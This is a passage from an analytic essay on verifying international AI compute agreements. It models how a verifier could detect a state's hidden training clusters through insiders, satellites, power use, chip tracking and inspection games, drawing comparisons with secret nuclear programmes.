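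Secrecy on the verifier's side, by contrast, could make the true hazard rate higher than the published dates suggest. Intelligence agencies often know about a site before they say so, and American officials said in 2009 that they had been following Fordow for years. Some states may also have abandoned programmes after a private warning that never became public. If agencies had found each of the four programmes a year before the dates used here, the estimate would rise only from 0.15 to 0.17 per year, so this effect looks smaller than the effect of missing cases unless the delays were long.

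### Why a data centre is not a nuclear plant

Nuclear work leaves physical evidence that can prove a violation even when inspectors arrive late. At Al Kibar in 2008, inspectors found particles of processed uranium after Syria had cleared the ruins. A data centre leaves no comparable residue, and the same chips can do lawful work once a run ends, so inspectors who arrive late may find only ordinary servers.

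A nuclear plant also stands out more, because few innocent buildings are full of centrifuges, while hundreds of data centres above 10 megawatts already exist. Both differences suggest that detection rates for hidden data centres would be lower than the nuclear record implies.

Large clusters, however, use far more electricity than small enrichment plants. A modern centrifuge plant that makes enough material for one bomb a year can run on roughly 100 kilowatts, the load of about 100 H100s. A cluster that performs 10^27 FLOP in nine months needs about a thousand times as much. A verifier could find such a cluster by its power and cooling, which was never realistic for a small enrichment plant. The comparison with nuclear plants therefore understates the chance of detecting large clusters and probably overstates it for small ones, which would mean a higher α for data centres than for nuclear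 sites.

The four programmes also lasted for years and were under construction for much of that time, whereas a cheater with 5,000 chips in an existing building could finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in about two months. Historical detection rates reflect clues that built up slowly, so we can't scale them down to such a short run with any confidence.

Private companies now sell satellite images that only superpowers had in the 1970s, and investigators can search trade records from their desks. But an agency for AI would start without the inspectors, legal powers and decades of experience that the IAEA had when Iran and Syria were building nuclear facilities in secret.

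### Which values the record supports

The leak rates imply a background hazard of 0.001 to 0.12 per year for a project with 500 staff. The upper end is close to the 0.1 used in the earlier examples, so those examples assumed a verifier who is fairly good at reaching insiders. At the lower end, a small, slow project would face almost no risk of being exposed by its own staff.

No record links the number of chips to the speed of detection, so k can't be estimated directly. The earlier examples assumed a size-dependent hazard of 1 per year for 100,000 chips. That is above the upper end of the 95% interval for the three nuclear sites, although better satellites and a much larger power load could justify it. Suppose a cluster of that size had the same total hazard as the nuclear sites, 0.27 per year, of which 0.1 was background. With an α of 2, the cluster size that minimizes the chance of detection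 for a 10^27 FLOP run would then be about 77,000 chips. That chance would be 19%, compared with 39% under the earlier assumption, excluding the risk of detection from buying the chips.

The plausible value of the exponent α depends on which signature matters most. If it is insiders, α would be well below 1, around 0.1 to 0.5 on the invented staffing figures. If it is independent clues from individual chips, α would be exactly 1. The satellite classifier suggests an α above 1 for sites close to the size at which they become visible from above. For clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, an α between 0.5 and 2 fits all of this, but nobody has measured it, and the one direct comparison between secret sites can't exclude zero. The evidence therefore does not show whether α is above or below 1, which determines whether a cheater who can buy chips without risk is safer with more of them.

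Purchase risk makes that uncertainty less important, because it produces a best cluster size even when α is 1, and that size does not depend on the unknown k. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, the PRISM leak rate and today's higher purchase risk give a best size of about 5,600 chips, with a run lasting 14 years. The FBI leak rate and the lower purchase risk of 2029 give about 138,000 chips and seven months. A 14-year run would make sense only if algorithmic progress had almost stopped, so while algorithms are still improving, a verifier has more reason to expect clusters near the upper end of that range.

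## How a verifier can make every cluster size risky

In the earlier sections, the cheater knew the verifier's methods and chose the safest cluster size in response. The verifier has to set up its satellites, chip records and whistleblower programmes first, without knowing which size the cheater will pick. It should therefore expect the cheater to pick the size least likely to be detected, and concentrate on raising the lowest value of h(N)/N, the hazard rate per chip.

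In the example with an α of 2, the chance of detection is lowest at about 31,600 chips, where it is 39% for a run of 10^27 FLOP. If the verifier bought satellites that detect clusters of more than 100,000 chips ten times as fast, the purchase would not raise this minimum, because a cheater using 31,600 chips would still have a 39% chance of detection.

### Where extra effort helps

Since a run lasts K/N years, reaching a cumulative hazard of H takes a hazard rate of

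h(N) = H × N / K.

The required rate is proportional to cluster size because a larger cluster finishes sooner. The table compares the rates in the example with those needed for a 63% chance of detection (an H of 1) at every size.

| Cluster size | Hazard rate in the example | Hazard rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.11 per year | 0.13 per year |
| 31,600 | 0.2 per year | 0.4 per year |
| 100,000 | 1.1 per year | 1.3 per year |
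| 1,000,000 | 100 per year | 13 per year |

The biggest shortfall is at 31,600 chips, where the rate has to double. At a million chips, the rate is almost eight times higher than necessary, so the verifier could move some analysts from very large sites to medium-sized ones. It could not ignore the large sites, because if the rate for a million chips fell to 1 per year, the cheater would switch to that size and have only an 8% chance of being detected.

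Shavit's random checks make every cluster size almost equally risky when the verifier knows about the chips. No single method does this for hidden clusters, so the verifier has to combine several.

Suppose it has a fixed budget to divide between raising the background hazard h0 and raising k, the constant in the size-dependent hazard, and that each grows in proportion to the money spent on it. If the cheater always uses the best size, the cumulative hazard is proportional to

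K × h0^(1−1/α) × k^(1/α).

The verifier maximises this by spending a share 1/α of the budget on k and the rest on the background hazard, h0. With an α of 2, the split is equal. With an α of 3, two-thirds should go to h0, because satellites already push the cheater towards small clusters, where insiders are the main danger. Real spending has diminishing returns, so these shares are only a rough guide.

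A hidden cluster is only one way to cheat. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four goals: checking that declared work is what the operator says it is, that it obeys the rules, that known clusters do no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden cluster. A careful cheater will choose the method that is least likely to be caught. If the verifier would catch 60% of hidden clusters but only 20% of secret runs in declared data centres, its chance of catching that cheater is about 20%.

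### Inspection games

Game theorists have studied contests like this since the early 1960s. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a model in which an inspector checks whether another party is keeping a legal obligation that it may want to break. Ideally, the inspector finds a scheme that makes the other party obey.

The first models dealt with a proposed ban on nuclear tests. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of events, such as earth tremors that might be secret explosions. The best-known version of the game is easiest to follow with two time periods and one inspection, a case covered by the formulas in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014).

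A state may violate the agreement once, in either period, and can see whether the inspector has already visited. The inspector loses 1 point if a violation goes undetected, gains 1 if it catches one, and scores 0 if the state obeys throughout. The table shows the inspector's final score for each pair of choices in the first period.

| First period | State obeys | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | −1 | +1 |
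| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

The top-left score is −1 because the inspector has used its only visit, so the state is free to violate in the second period. If the inspector waits and the state obeys, the inspector can still visit in the second period, so the state obeys then too.

An inspector with a predictable plan always loses a point, because the state violates in the other period. If the inspector instead visits in the first period with probability p, its expected score is −p if the state obeys at first, and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 if the state violates immediately. These are equal when p is 1/3, so the expected score is then −1/3 whatever the state does. Random visits therefore cut the expected loss by two-thirds. If catching a violation were worth 3 points instead of 1, the best p would be 1/5 and the expected loss would also be 1/5.

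A cheater hiding a cluster picks its size instead of a time period, and the verifier spreads its effort until no size is safer than the others. Von Stengel shows that the inspector's best schedule does not depend on how many violations have already succeeded, so it doesn't matter that a verifier usually can't know this number. Von Stengel also shows that if the inspector can commit to a random schedule in advance, the state does best to obey for as long as inspections remain. A verifier should therefore announce that it searches for clusters of every size, keep its next targets secret, and avoid a small quota of visits that a cheater can count down.

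When an agreement has many members, the verifier must also decide how to divide inspections among them. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) models this problem as a game with several players and examines when inspections deter violations.

### What each measure is worth

The table shows how several improvements would affect a 10^27 FLOP run in the example with an α of 2. In each case, the cheater responds by choosing the best cluster size still available. The risk from purchases is covered later.

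| Change | Cheater's best size | Run length | H | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31,600 | 2.5 years | 0.50 | 39% |
| Background hazard doubled | 44,700 | 1.8 years | 0.71 | 51% |
| Size-dependent hazard doubled | 22,400 | 3.5 years | 0.71 | 51% |
| Hidden stock limited to 20,000 chips | 20,000 | 4.0 years | 0.55 | 43% |
| Hidden stock limited to 10,000 chips | 10,000 | 7.9 years | 0.87 | 58% |
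| Limit of 10,000 and background hazard doubled | 10,000 | 7.9 years | 1.66 | 81% |
| Limit of 10,000 and size-dependent hazard doubled | 10,000 | 7.9 years | 0.95 | 61% |

Whistleblower programmes and intelligence work raise the background hazard, while power records and satellites raise the size-dependent hazard. Doubling either has the same effect on the lowest possible H, which is 2K√(h0 × k). Changing the cluster size in response helps the cheater very little, lowering H from 0.75 at the original 31,600 chips to 0.71.

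Chip tracking limits how many chips a cheater can hide. A limit of 10,000 chips raises H more than either doubling does, because the run then takes 7.9 years. A limit of 20,000 has little effect, and one above 31,600 has none.

The last two rows show that a tight limit on chips works better with a higher risk from insiders than with better satellites. Under such a limit, a small cluster must stay secret for years, so doubling the risk from insiders raises the chance of detection from 58% to 81%. Better satellites raise it only to 61%, because a small cluster is hard to see.

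Chip tracking and supply-chain audits also raise the one-off risk of being detected when buying chips. The next table includes this risk at the earlier value of 3 × 10^−6 per chip and doubles each hazard in turn, with no limit on the number of chips.

| Change | Detection of a 10^27 FLOP run | Detection of a 10^25 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 3.1% |
| Background hazard doubled | 56% | 4.3% |
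| Size-dependent hazard doubled | 54% | 3.1% |
| Purchase risk per chip doubled | 49% | 4.3% |

For the smaller run, better satellites make almost no difference. Insiders and purchase records matter more, but doubling either still leaves the cheater a more than 95% chance of escaping. The verifier would have to raise both about 22-fold to catch half of such runs. A stock limit would have to be around 100 chips to affect a 10^25 FLOP run as much as a 10,000-chip limit affects a 10^27 FLOP run.

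### How ready these measures are

Measures that rely on people are the quickest to introduce. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to implement, since many already exist in other fields. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023.

An employee of a secret state project would need much more protection than an employee of an American bank. Baker and colleagues suggest that states regularly send relevant staff to an office secured by the verifier, where every visit lasts the same amount of time so that nobody can tell who reported something. They also suggest offering asylum, but they do not know whether these measures would work against a state that picks loyal staff and tells each of them very little.

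AI may also reduce the number of people who know about a project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft staff) and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and warned that automation could shrink such teams. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, noted in August 2026 that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected AI research to be fully automated by 2028. If smaller teams halved the background hazard in the example, the chance of detection would fall from 39% to 30%.

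Existing intelligence agencies and satellites can reveal roughly what computing and power infrastructure a country has and make undeclared sites harder to hide, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study by Harack, Trager and colleagues. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement because a determined state could evade them, but add that evasion may involve outside contractors who could reveal it. IFP recommended that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' help, which suggests this ability is not yet well established.

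Chip tracking is technically simple but difficult to apply to chips already sold. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. Harack and colleagues recommend better tracking of chips and chipmaking machines as an early step for cooperating states.

Tracking new chips misses those a state hid before the agreement. Limiting hidden chips to 10,000 H100-equivalents is the most effective single measure in the first table, but also the hardest to achieve. It would require accounting for all but 0.05% of today's 20.2 million H100-equivalents, and the AI Futures Project's estimate of how much China could divert starts at about twice the limit.

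Harack and colleagues concluded that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on the computations inside data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They thought engineers might need as little as several months to build monitoring devices that sit outside the chips, but would need years to add new security features inside them. The devices would monitor declared clusters, so they would help inspectors find hidden ones only by freeing up time to search for them. In August 2026, IFP was still calling for a consortium to build prototypes and for a first fully verifiable data centre.

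### False alarms and intrusive inspections

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as an extension of statistical testing, in which an inspector who requires less evidence catches more violations but raises more false alarms.

If investigators have limited staff, a lower standard can reduce the number of violations they confirm. Suppose they can check 33 leads a year, about as many false leads as 670 large data centres produced in the earlier example, and a hidden site has a hazard rate of 0.2 per year. A lower standard doubles that rate to 0.4 but produces ten times as many false leads. Investigators can then check only about a tenth of all leads, so the effective hazard rate falls to 0.04.

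A treaty may limit visits even more than staffing does. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative*, an essay for the security website War on the Rocks, that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could distinguish explosions from earthquakes, but they could also spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

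Seven visits would cover about a fifth of the 33 false leads. If the verifier also searched for clusters of 100 chips, it would have to watch about 17,000 data centres. At the same error rate, that would produce 850 false leads a year, and seven visits would cover less than 1% of them.

Daley argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. The data that reveal a forbidden training run can also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power or which sites do military work. A state that fears this exposure will restrict access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, and the fear of spying grows. In the model, a tool that should double the hazard rate could lower it instead if the inspected state responds by withdrawing other access.

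Daley mainly proposes monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from other secrets and lets the inspected state check what the verifier has collected. No one has shown that this works against a hostile state. Daley also recommends joint tests of the equipment before governments settle their positions, but the scientists who did this for the nuclear test ban took two decades.

A verifier can also reduce the harm each false alarm does. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation and more intrusive checks, and temporarily shutting down clusters only in extreme cases. They also suggest paying whistleblowers only when independent evidence confirms an allegation. These steps protect innocent sites, but every extra step before a shutdown lengthens the response lag.

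### When training needs less compute

All of these measures become less effective as algorithms improve. If a model that needed 10^27 FLOP this year needs a third as much next year, the lowest H the cheater can achieve also falls by two-thirds. In the example, the chance of detection drops from 39% to 15% after one year and 5% after two. To keep it at 39%, the verifier would have to triple both hazards every year.

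A limit on hidden chips would also have to fall from 10,000 to about 3,000 after one year and 1,000 after two. A cheater can also undermine the limit by waiting for better algorithms. Suppose that algorithms improve threefold a year, that insiders may expose the project while it waits, and that the size-dependent hazard applies only during training. Without a limit, the cheater's best plan is to wait about a year and a half and then train for five or six months on 31,600 chips, with a 22% chance of detection. With a limit of 10,000 chips, its best plan is to wait two years and then train for ten months, with a 26% chance of detection. If algorithms don't improve, the same limit raises the chance from 39% to 58%.

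Baker and colleagues accept that no verifier can prevent a given level of AI ability forever. They see verification as a way to gain time for defences, and say governments could gain more time by restricting chip production and perhaps costly experiments on algorithms. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities by doing more computation when it answers questions, without another training run.

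Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training spread over several sites will become almost as efficient as training at a single site. If that happens, verification would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

### A race between detection and concealment

Detection and concealment technologies may both improve during a long run. David Allison and Stephen Herzog model this for secret nuclear weapons programmes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. On the index described earlier, detection starts at 50 and concealment at 20. Concealment improves smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, because companies keep developing general-purpose AI and manufacturing tools. Detection improves in occasional steps, because governments tend to upgrade it after a crisis.

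The paper considers three speeds for concealment technology and two programmes of detection upgrades. The ordinary programme adds 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. The ambitious one adds 12 points in year one and 10 each in years three and six, and makes detection more sensitive to any lead over concealment. States attempt secret programmes at an average rate of 0.05 per year. In a second version, this rate can rise up to fourfold when concealment is far ahead.

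The table gives the probability that at least one attempt escapes detection within ten years.

| Initial doubling time for concealment | Ordinary upgrades | Ambitious upgrades | Ordinary, with more attempts | Ambitious, with more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Early, ambitious upgrades almost eliminate the risk when concealment improves slowly, but reduce it much less when concealment improves quickly. Allison and Herzog find that, when concealment is improving fast, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling the upgrade's size does. When concealment improves fastest, they recommend controlling the spread of the enabling technology and reducing states' reasons to want nuclear weapons.

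The poor results in the bottom row depend heavily on the assumptions. Even the ambitious programme raises detection only to 82, while concealment can approach 120. Faster AI progress also speeds up concealment but doesn't make the detection upgrades larger or earlier, even though the paper describes how AI could improve detection.

The model also includes a 10% minimum chance of detection, however good concealment becomes. The paper says that raising this minimum to 15% would halve the number of undetected attempts under very fast AI progress. But its own formula gives a reduction of only about 6%, because the maximum share of attempts that go undetected falls from 90% to 85%.

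Allison and Herzog present the index as a way to structure the problem, not to predict the future. Their model doesn't include the size or length of a secret programme, but the race between concealment and detection affects both. If concealment improves faster and every hazard rate in the cluster example halves each year, the chance of detecting a two-and-a-half-year run on 31,600 chips falls from 39% to 21%, and the chance for a 7.9-year run on 10,000 chips falls from 58% to 15%. The slower run is then safer for the cheater, so a 10,000-chip limit no longer raises the chance of detection. If detection improves faster and the rates double each year, the same limit makes the cheater almost certain to be caught.
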